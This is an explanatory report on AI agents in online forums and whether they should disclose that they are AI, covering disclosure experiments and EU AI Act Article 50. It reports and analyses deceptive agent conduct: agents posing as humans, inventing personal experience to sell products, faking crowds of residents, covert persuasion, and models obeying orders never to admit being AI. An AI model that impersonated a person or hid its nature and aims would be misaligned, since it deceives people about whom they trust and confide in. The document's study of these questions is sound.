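Accusing accounts of being agents can also threaten pseudonymous speech. Some people can speak freely only if they withhold their names, for instance because they fear retaliation. Enforcing a disclosure rule requires investigating accounts that look like agents, and people who are wrongly suspected may be able to clear themselves only by revealing who they are. Lamo and Calo imagine an account that posts eccentric criticism of a local politician. The politician reports it to a prosecutor as an illegal bot, and the prosecutor can settle the matter only by finding whoever is behind the account. If that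 turns out to be a human critic, the politician learns the critic's name. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned California's legislature in 2018 that a bot-labelling bill would lead platforms to label innocent users as bots or delete their accounts.

Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019 that most people could prove they were human by holding a conversation. That no longer works, because language models can hold one too, so the objection is stronger now than when Lamo and Calo made it. To address it, they suggested that a platform or a trusted third party could certify that an account holder is human without publishing a name, and that the law could penalise people who make false reports to silence someone. Without protections like these, a forum would do better to act on clear evidence, such as an operator's admission, than to demand proof of identity from everyone who writes oddly.

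The last objection is that only honest operators will obey a disclosure rule. Linus Torvalds (2026), who created the Linux kernel, wrote in an email about a draft policy on AI-generated code that people who submit careless AI work will not label it, so the policy is only "for good actors". A disclosure rule could also make hidden agents more credible, because readers who come to expect labels may assume that an unlabeled post was written by a person. Experiments with images suggest that this effect is real but small. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) found that it was about a fifth as large as the drop in perceived authenticity that labels caused directly.

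A disclosure rule would justify trusting unlabelled accounts somewhat more. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are agents, and a new rule leads 60 of those agents to label themselves. The chance that an unlabelled account is an agent falls from 10% to about 4% (40 of 940). But readers may treat 4% as zero, and the remaining 40 probably include most of the agents whose operators have something to hide. The rule is still of some use against these agents, because a moderator who catches one can remove it for breaking the rule without having to show what harm it did.

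### Positions in between

Gausen and colleagues propose that an AI should disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, to protect people without spoiling role-play. They separate identity from role. A companion chatbot could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but would have to admit to being an AI if the user asked whether it was human. They considered a universal code phrase that would always trigger disclosure, but rejected it because inexperienced users wouldn't know it and attackers would know what to suppress.

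They concede that this can't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who receive a ransom call in a child's cloned voice. Most readers of a thread won't ask either, though one sceptic's question could inform all of them. But the question is awkward to put to a person, and a community whose members routinely ask it has already lost some of the trust that disclosure is supposed to protect.

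Others would require disclosure only from agents that sell or campaign, where operators have obvious motives to deceive. Brookings' *The Case for AI Transparency Requirements* predicts that companies will find that advertisements and sales pitches get more attention if they seem to come from a person. Google launched Duplex, a telephone assistant that books restaurant tables, with a realistic human voice and no disclosure, and added disclosure only under public pressure. Lamo and Calo prefer narrower rules like these, each tied to a specific harm, and California's bot law roughly follows this pattern. But the boundaries are hard to draw. Lamo and Calo themselves describe the line between election speech and other political speech as hazy. The rules would also miss an agent that invents a bereavement for a support group, because it is neither selling nor campaigning.

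A rule requiring disclosure only for unattended posting would exempt everyone who approves what is posted under their name. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study based on imagined writing scenarios, gives this exemption some support, because people saw more need for disclosure when the AI contributed more and the writer adopted its words more directly. Readers also saw more need for it than writers did. The gap widened when the writer's use of AI was less intentional, with readers seeing more need for disclosure and writers seeing less. If agent operators react as those writers did, a forum shouldn't let them decide when disclosure is needed.

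This rule would have exempted the Zurich accounts, although the people who argued with them were just as deceived. Operators could also escape it by approving posts carelessly.

Finally, each community could decide for itself. A software project and a grief forum have different needs, and their members know those needs better than a legislature does. Different local rules also let people compare what works. But a small forum has few ways to make an operator comply, and an operator with accounts on two hundred sites would have to follow two hundred sets of rules. A default would help, such as having agents label themselves wherever a community has not decided otherwise.

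### Keeping agents out, labelled or not

The stricter view is that disclosure isn't enough when people came to interact with other people. The Hacker News guidelines ban generated comments because "HN is for conversation between humans", and labeling a generated comment doesn't make a human its author. Walsh gives a commercial parallel in online poker, where most sites ban bots, which never tire and calculate the odds very accurately. A player who has paid to compete with other people gains little from knowing that the winner was a program.

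Excluding agents protects volunteers' time better than requiring disclosure does, because nobody has to review the labelled contributions, but the forum also loses any good ones. Exclusion also gives operators a reason to hide their agents, since labelled agents are the easiest to remove. Lamo and Calo predicted that once labels make bots easy to sort, users will want to block all of them, and that foreign governments could block bots that criticise them. The essay by astral100 describes people who already block labelled agents on sight. A community can reasonably decide to exclude agents, but it shouldn't then expect many of them to disclose themselves.

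### Three posts by one agent

Suppose an agent runs unattended under an ordinary human name, with no label identifying it as an AI. It sends an open-source project a correct fix for a crash. In a hiking forum, it recommends a pair of boots that have "lasted me three winters", and its operator earns a commission on each sale. In a town's discussion group, it argues against a planned bus lane, using accurate figures, when no vote is due.

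| Position | Bug fix | Boots | Bus lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | Label | Label | Label |
| Only when asked | Silent until asked | Silent until asked | Silent until asked |
| Only when selling or campaigning | No label | Label | Probably no label |
| Only when unattended | Label | Label | Label |
| Each community decides | The project's rule | The forum's rule | The group's rule |
| Exclude agents | Barred | Barred | Barred |

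The case for a label is weakest for the bug fix, because the maintainers can test it. They might still want to know whom to ask if it breaks something next year, so the operator's name would be more useful to them than the word "AI". The fix also takes an opportunity away from a beginner if the project had reserved the task for one.

The boot recommendation rests entirely on three winters of experience that never happened. Nobody can judge it on its merits, because that experience was supposed to be its only merit. The rule about selling covers this post only because of the commission. If the operator had merely wanted to make the account look like a real person's, the story would be just as false, but the rule would no longer apply.

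The bus-lane comment is a harder case. Readers can check its figures, and a label might not make it less convincing. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between labelled and unlabelled policy messages. But readers will also count the comment as the view of one resident. One false resident hardly matters, but forty could change what the town seems to think, and someone reading a single comment can't tell whether it is one of many. A rule limited to election campaigns would not cover such a comment.

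If the operator approves each post, the rule for unattended posting no longer covers any of them, although nothing has changed for readers. For posts like those about the boots and the bus lane, a general duty to label is therefore more convincing than an exemption for approved posts. For the bug fix, the project's own rule seems good enough.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

No amount of research would settle some of these disputes. People disagree about whether a deception that harms nobody is still wrong, and about whether a forum is mainly a source of good answers or a place to be among other people. kelnos and the person who wrote the post against the Hacker News ban could agree on every fact about a comment and still disagree about whether it belonged there. Whether catching hidden operators justifies the risk to pseudonymous speakers is also a question of values, although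 the answer depends on how large that risk is. astral100, with reservations, compares mandatory labels to forcing a human group to identify itself. The comparison has moral force only if a label can harm an agent's interests, which is partly a question about what agents are.

Other disputes are about facts. *Automated Propaganda* (2025) opposes legally required labels on political bots, arguing that people reason very poorly about the information that an account is a bot and that the threat of coordinated disinformation appears overstated. If both claims are true, the argument from numbers is much weaker, whatever one thinks of deception. The factual questions also include how many operators would comply, how far readers would over-trust unlabelled accounts, and how many innocent people would be accused under a given method of enforcement. The conflict with pseudonymity also depends on a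 factual question, which is whether people can prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

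## What changes when people are told they are dealing with an AI?

Experiments on disclosure usually keep an AI's behaviour the same and vary only what people are told about it, so any difference in their responses comes from the disclosure. The effect depends on which response researchers measure. In older experiments, people cooperated less with bots and bought less from them when they knew they were bots. In newer ones, AI labels have barely made content less persuasive, although people tend to trust labelled work less.

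### Cooperation and sales

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 698 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. People played at least 50 rounds against either another person or a bot. The bot rewarded cooperation, sometimes forgave a lapse and punished prolonged defection. The researchers told about half the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

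Overall, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. Bots that passed as human did best, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds while the bots sustained it. When players knew that their partner was a bot, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated the bots' advantage. Players kept this bias for all 50 rounds, despite seeing how the bot behaved. The researchers then told 190 more players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

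Some of the penalty may have come from the bots' own behavior. The algorithm learned to expect less from players who knew they were playing a bot, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

Disclosure had a much larger effect on sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. A release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, attributes the fall mainly to customers pushing back.

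Both experiments predate ChatGPT. The sales chatbots followed a fixed script, and the game's bots only chose between two moves. *When Trust Collides* (2025) returns to the prisoner's dilemma because earlier work rarely separated language models from simpler, rule-based bots. It also reviews evidence that disclosing that an agent is an AI can increase trust and cooperation. The 2019 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much an agent would lose by disclosing itself today.

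### Persuasion

The early evidence on persuasion was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

Larger experiments have since found that an AI label alone has little or no effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* tested messages in which GPT-4o argued for little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages moved readers by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 94.6% of the readers who saw the AI label believed it, its estimated effect compared with no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73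 to 1.96). The label also made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the message was. Older readers, however, responded less well to an AI label than to one naming a human expert.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversation in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. All participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no further disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its persuasive goal.

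| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no measurable difference, while revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved the effect. It is unclear which part of the longer card caused the reduction. Reading that a chatbot was instructed to hide its goal might put people off more than learning that it has one.

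*Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken this effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimate is imprecise, and the warning could have reduced the effect by about six points. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. Among 2,610 people, a plain AI disclosure had no measurable effect. More explicit warnings made the chatbot seem less objective but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice.

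Participants may have already known they were talking to an AI, which could explain the results for conversations but not for written messages. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, including the group that saw no label. But only 31% of people who read the written messages without a label thought an AI had written them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which AI conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human.

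A better explanation is that facts and arguments persuade people regardless of who supplies them. In *Just the Facts*, the AI lost much of its effect only when the researchers stopped it from using evidence or reasoned counterargument. If this is right, labels should matter more for personal testimony. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* likewise predicts that labels would reduce the persuasiveness of human-sounding appeals more, but did not test any. The Zurich experiment on Reddit used plenty of invented testimony, but no group saw comments labelled as AI-generated. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has since analysed the tactics in those comments, but this cannot show how labels would have changed their effect.

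Labeling an AI can even make people more receptive to its arguments. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to arguments against their political views when they thought the source was an AI. They were also more willing to share those arguments and felt less hostile to the other side. An operator who wants to reach political opponents might therefore benefit from disclosure.

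### When the AI hides itself or its aim

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give some indication of how persuasive an undisclosed AI could be. They compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. The humans included former world debating champions and professional canvassers, who could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the elite debaters did, and by 5.9 more than the canvassers. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased the average donation by about 21p over a neutral conversation, while the canvassers increased it by about 7p.

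The researchers never told people whether their partner was an AI, so these results show what an undisclosed AI can do but not how much a label would reduce its advantage. That advantage seems to come from making more claims, accurate or not. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, people rated it as more human, but it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. An agent that imitates a person closely may therefore have to give up some of its advantage. This tradeoff matters less in a forum, where long posts are normal and nobody sees how quickly someone types.

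Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is about 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

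This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change its users' politics by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show that concealment makes an argument less persuasive. The open conversation was about the policy, while the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so the groups differed in how much argument they saw as well as in what they knew about it. If the researchers measured opinion soon after the open conversation, some of the 21 points would probably have faded later, as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did.

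The participants also knew that they were using a chatbot rather than talking to a supposed neighbour, and nothing in the experiment resembles an agent on r/ChangeMyView, where people come specifically to argue. A hidden agent can also cause harms other than changing opinions, such as misleading people about who they are confiding in and wasting volunteers' time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the impressive results from studies of AI persuasion have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of it at work. This absence makes enormous effects less likely, but it is weaker evidence against small ones, since a successful covert campaign would leave little to find.

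### Trust in people who disclose

People often trust someone less when that person discloses using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, covering tasks from communications and analytics to art. Disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory. The reduction was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. In an account published by the University of Arizona, the researchers say it is unclear whether the effect will fade as AI becomes more common.

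These experiments concern people who use AI for their work, so they apply most directly to someone who posts an AI-edited comment. An agent does not have a reputation to lose in quite the same way, though its operator may.

Labels also reduce trust in the text itself. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and reduced readers' interest in the policy, but not their support for it.

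The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. This gives some reason to expect the penalty to shrink as people become more familiar with the technology, especially since about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about it when they were surveyed in mid-2024.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) studied comments with different source labels. Participants preferred human authors, then humans helped by AI, then AI helped by humans, then AI alone. They liked "no disclosure" least of all. An AI label was therefore better received than silence in the study, but it may not be in a forum, where an undisclosed comment looks like any other and readers may not notice that information is missing. Some participants also doubted the labels. They suspected that polished comments labelled as human came from an AI, and took typos in AI-labelled comments as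 signs of a person.

### Trust in everything without a label

Labelling some posts can change how people read the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. The effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Those warnings concern false content, not AI authorship, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar, fairly small effect with labels on AI images.

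Mixing human and AI content can also make people more suspicious. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed that the set contained both human and AI profiles, a result researchers call the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in marketplace reviews, argues that Amazon is such a mixed setting. Nobody can verify who wrote a given book there, so suspicion can fall on any title.

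The two effects have opposite influences on how much readers trust an unlabelled post. If members know that agents are present but none carry labels, they may suspect everyone, including humans, as Campbell found on Reddit. Once some agents carry labels, an unlabelled post becomes more believable, whether a human or a hidden agent wrote it. Whether a labelling rule helps readers on balance depends on what share of operators follow it, and no experiment has varied that share in a working forum.

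### The incentive to stay unlabelled

In many markets, silence about quality is a bad sign. For example, a restaurant that won't display its hygiene rating probably has a poor one. In a human forum, an account's silence about being an AI is much weaker evidence that it is one, because most accounts belong to people, who have nothing to disclose.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) applies George Akerlof's work on markets where sellers know more than buyers to research papers, and concludes that voluntary disclosure does not lead to a workable standard. It also notes that many journals forbid peer reviewers from using AI, so a reviewer who has used it can't disclose it without admitting to a breach. The operator of an agent on a forum that bans agents is in the same position.

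*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) analyses creators' incentives when a platform requires disclosure, detects AI imperfectly and penalises those who don't comply. A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why the incentive differs between agents.

The agent that recommends boots for a commission might sell 100 pairs a month while passing as a hiker and 20 when labelled as an AI, roughly the drop that Luo and colleagues found. If exposure would wipe out the whole month's sales, the agent sells more on average by hiding unless the chance of exposure is above 80%. An agent that fixes software bugs might get 100 fixes accepted while hidden and 90 when labelled. If exposure would lose it all 100, hiding gets more fixes accepted on average only while the chance of exposure is below 10%.

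At a 30% chance of exposure, the bug-fixing agent's operator would therefore disclose and the boot seller would not. Yet the boot seller's readers need the label more, because they can't test a story about three winters on the trail. To make disclosure the better choice for the boot seller, the forum would have to add a penalty worth more than about 167 pairs of boots or raise the chance of exposure well above 30%.

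Political campaigns are a partial exception. If an AI label hardly affects persuasion, a campaign that argues with facts loses little by accepting one. It has more reason to resist disclosing its purpose. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the longer card also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, while the plain AI label did not. Campaigns that fake the number of their supporters have even more to lose. If forty agents posing as residents opposed to a bus lane were labeled, they might argue just as well, but readers would know that they were not forty residents.

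### What nobody has measured in a forum

Most persuasion experiments pay participants to read the AI's message or talk with it, whereas forum members can scroll past. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Nearly all the evidence on labels concerns acceptance. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also criticises the reliance on enforced exposure, which leaves out whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. Even if a label has no effect on people who have to read a message, it might lead most of an agent's readers on a forum to skip its posts.

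Field evidence is only starting to appear. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) is a registered randomised trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with a control group and four groups that see different AI labels. It is designed to measure how credible users find the content and how much they engage with it.

These experiments leave out much of what forums care about. They don't measure whether labels save volunteers time, or how many good contributions maintainers would reject because of them. They also don't show whether a labelled account of illness or bereavement would still comfort anyone in a support group, or whether people would discount forty labelled comments when judging what a town thinks. Nobody has measured the effect in a forum of naming an agent's operator rather than only marking the account as AI. Nor has anyone measured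 the effect of labels in a forum over a year or more, by which time members might have stopped noticing them or left because there were so many.

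## What does the EU AI Act require of agents that talk to people?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required AI systems that talk to people, including agents as well as chatbots, to make clear that they are AI. But the duty falls mainly on whoever builds an agent, and the operator who sends it into a forum often has no duty to disclose anything.

Article 50 is short, and most of the detail comes from the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 20 July 2026. The full text is formally the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, C(2026) 5054. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's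 *EU AI Act Update*.

### Providers and deployers

A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the system is free. A company that builds a chatbot only for its own customer service is a provider, and so is one that retrains another company's system and releases the result as its own.

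A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, meaning it decides what the system is for and how to use it, even if it lacks technical control. If an advertising agency's staff run an agent on the agency's instructions, the agency is the deployer, not the staff. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers either.

An agent's operator can therefore be a provider, a deployer, both or neither. A shop that subscribes to a ready-made agent and has it answer questions in a forum is a deployer, and the company that sells the agent is the provider. A shop that builds its own agent is both.

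| Part of Article 50 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them by biometric data |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest |

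Providers outside the EU have the same duties if they sell their systems there or if people in the EU use the output. The Commission makes an exception for use in the EU that is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. An American company that sells an agent to Europeans is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether the Act covers someone in Texas who builds an agent for an American forum that a few Europeans happen to read.

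### The four-part test

Article 50(1) applies only if a system passes all four parts of a test in the Guidelines:

- **It is an AI system.** Simple automatic replies are not.
- **Its provider intends it to interact with people.** Information or actions must be able to pass in both directions. One question and one answer are enough, and the system can speak first.
- **The interaction is direct.** The system sends its own messages, instead of drafting them for a person to pass on.
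- **The other party is a human being.** Messages between two programs don't count if no person is meant to see them.

An agent that posts in a forum and answers replies clearly interacts directly with people, but one that posts every morning and never reads the replies is harder to classify. The Commission counts AI content that prompts a human response as interaction, but it also expects people to be able to give the system some input.

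Because Article 50(1) covers only AI systems that interact directly with people, the duty to disclose depends largely on whether a person really approves the messages. A support worker who uses AI to draft replies has nothing to disclose under this article. But the Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the rule. AI-written replies need disclosure unless people have properly reviewed and sent them and are the main participants in the conversation. An operator who approves hundreds of drafts without reading them would probably still have to disclose.

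The Commission's examples of covered systems include "AI bots on social networks and media" and coding agents that can interact directly with people. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet, in which case they should design and instruct it to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person. Any agent with a web browser might join a forum, so this seems to cover almost every general-purpose agent on sale.

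### Naming the person behind the agent

The Guidelines also require agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as their artificial nature, a duty that Article 50(1) does not mention. The Commission reasons that people should be able to see who delegated authority to an agent and who is accountable for its actions. Knowing the person behind the agent would be more useful to someone in Shambaugh's position, who knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI but not whose.

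It is also the half more open to challenge. The Act requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators never passed. In November 2025, before the Guidelines existed, Chan concluded that Article 50 does not require anyone to reveal whose AI system is involved.

The Commission does not explain what counts as naming the person. If an operator's username is enough, the rule would hardly help someone with a complaint. If a legal name is required, people who are allowed to post under a pseudonym would lose that protection when they post through an agent. An agent may also act for someone other than its operator. When an agency runs an agent to promote a client's boots, "on whose behalf" seems to refer to the client, which would be useful for readers to know. The Commission encourages agents to prove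 their identity where feasible, for instance with the EU's digital identity wallets, but does not require it.

### When and how to disclose

People must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with it. This applies separately to each person, so an agent that says it is an AI on page one of a thread has not informed someone who first replies to it on page six. The Commission also does not count information that people can easily miss in normal use, such as a notice behind several layers of menus. A label beside the agent's name on every post would therefore be much safer than a line in its profile.

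Readers who never reply may not be entitled to disclosure under Article 50(1). The Guidelines describe the people it concerns as those "directly interacting" with the system. People who merely see AI-generated content come under Article 50(2) and 50(4). On a strict reading, an agent could leave its posts unlabelled and disclose itself only to people who reply to it. Most people in a thread only read, so they would see an ordinary-looking account.

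One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where the risks are greater, including when an agent talks to children, people in emotional distress, or people seeking health, legal or financial advice. An agent in a bereavement forum would probably need to repeat its disclosure. The Commission also wants notices to be proportionate, so that people don't start to ignore them.

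Providers must also ensure that a system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. This is close to what Gausen and colleagues proposed. In their tests, however, models nearly always obeyed an order never to admit being an AI. A provider whose product obeys such an order appears to be in breach, even though the operator gave the order, so providers have a reason to make disclosure hard to switch off. The operator who decided to deceive the forum is only a deployer, and so has broken no duty under Article 50(1) and faces no penalty under it.

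Several kinds of notice are insufficient on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, the web address or the documentation
- a machine-readable mark that people can't see
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like persona that could mislead people
- a general notice that a website's services use AI
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

The Commission wants people to be told explicitly that the other party is not human. The name TomWikiAssist would not have been enough, and Reddit's "[App]" label may not be either, since many apps are not AI.

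### When it is obvious

A provider does not have to disclose that a system is an AI if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The standard comes from EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside its target audience, and then asks whether an average member of that group would realise it is an AI.

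The Guidelines limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and people's general awareness that bots exist is not enough. The provider can't rely on the exception if the general public can reach the system, including children or others who are less likely to recognise it as AI, so the exception is unavailable on nearly every open forum.

Whether the exception applies depends on the setting. A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers is exempt because they have no reason to expect a human. If a similar model sends an unsolicited fix to a public project and argues with the maintainers, they may well think they are dealing with a person. The exception is much more plausible on Moltbook, where visitors come to watch agents.

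Forum members could also meet undisclosed AI agents run by the police. Article 50(1) exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. The exemption does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes.

### Machine-readable marks

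Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a way that software can read, and to give people who encounter the content a means of detecting the marks. A moderator could then run a suspicious comment through a detection tool. The duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing, so correcting a comment's grammar with AI should not add a mark.

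The marks will probably be less useful for forum posts than for pictures. Chan says watermarks, which hide a pattern in the content, are less reliable in text than in images, audio or video, and even less reliable in short text. A forum comment may be only two sentences long. Metadata, which accompanies the content, is easy to remove. Even if a mark remains, it doesn't show that an agent posted the text.

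Article 50(2) does not require AI-generated source code, or the comments that form part of it, to be marked, so LLVM's rule about labelling machine-generated contributions goes beyond what the Article requires.

### Likes and shares

An agent can influence a forum without writing anything, by upvoting or sharing posts. In 2025, Chan argued that Article 50(2) probably requires providers to mark these actions too. The Act requires providers to mark a system's "outputs", and its definition of an AI system lists "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among them. The list begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive. Software also often represents an agent's actions as text, which Article 50(2) explicitly covers.

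Chan admits that this reading of "outputs" is broad enough to include the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word, which almost nobody sees. The argument therefore depends heavily on the rule's purpose. Chan is concerned about false popularity, which marks on actions could help a platform filter out. False popularity can also affect markets, since traders buy shares partly because they seem popular, as happened with GameStop.

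The Guidelines, by contrast, require no mark on an agent's action if people are not meant to perceive it directly, as with web requests and browser actions. Chan could reply that people do see the result of a like, because the count goes up. But the Commission also limits the duty to actions that produce AI-generated audio, images, video or text, and a like is none of these in any ordinary sense.

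Article 50(1) is also unlikely to cover an account that only clicks "like", since it is hardly having an exchange with anyone. Forty agents could probably upvote the same comment without anyone having to disclose them under Article 50. A court could still prefer Chan's reading.

### Posts on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) is the only part of Article 50 that requires operators, as deployers, to label what their agents write. It covers only text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Guidelines interpret this broadly. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment and consumer safety, and the text can convey opinions as well as facts. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, which covers a public forum but not a small private chat.

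Deployers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Checking only the grammar is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI. The Commission adds that the public should be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. An operator who uses this exemption properly would therefore be easier to hold to account than one who only adds an AI label.

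Applied to three posts by unattended agents (a correct bug fix, a paid recommendation for boots and an argument against a bus lane), the duties look like this:

| Post | Provider builds in disclosure, 50(1) | Provider marks the text, 50(2) | Operator labels the post, 50(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Yes, if the agent deals with the maintainers | Not the code | No |
| Boots | Yes, if it talks to other members | Yes | Probably not, because it is advertising |
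| Bus lane | Yes, if it talks to other members | Yes | Yes for a business or campaign group, no for a private person |

Advertising would need a label under Article 50(4) if it made claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. Separate EU consumer law prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, and an agent's false claim to have worn a pair of boots for three winters could well be one.

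### Platforms, private users and researchers

A forum that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages such sites to preserve labels and help people recognise AI content, but sites that don't do so aren't in breach of Article 50. If a site runs its own AI, as Facebook does with Meta AI, it has the same duties as any other company that does so.

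People who use an AI system privately don't have a deployer's duties, even when the effects are public. The Commission gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exemption does not cover professional activity, which includes activity that regularly earns the person money. The operator of the agent that earns a commission on boots would therefore be a deployer. The provider keeps all of its own duties even when the system is used privately.

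The Act also excludes systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific purposes. Under the Guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation don't have to tell participants that they may be talking to an AI. A team in the EU repeating the Zurich experiment on Reddit could argue that its purpose was just as scientific. It would still have to follow data-protection law and research ethics, but the Act might not require it to disclose the AI to the people whose views it tried to change.

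### A hobbyist's homemade agent

Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon downloads free agent software, connects it to models from three companies and lets it post in a gardening forum as "Claire". The agent runs unattended and earns the hobbyist no money. Members ask Claire about tomato blight and believe they are talking to a person.

The forum has no disclosure duty because it is only a host. The model companies probably have no duty for Claire either, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and does not explicitly cover the general-purpose models inside them. The Commission still encourages model companies to build in disclosure. Article 50 would apply to a company that sold the hobbyist a finished agent, because that company would be the provider of an AI system.

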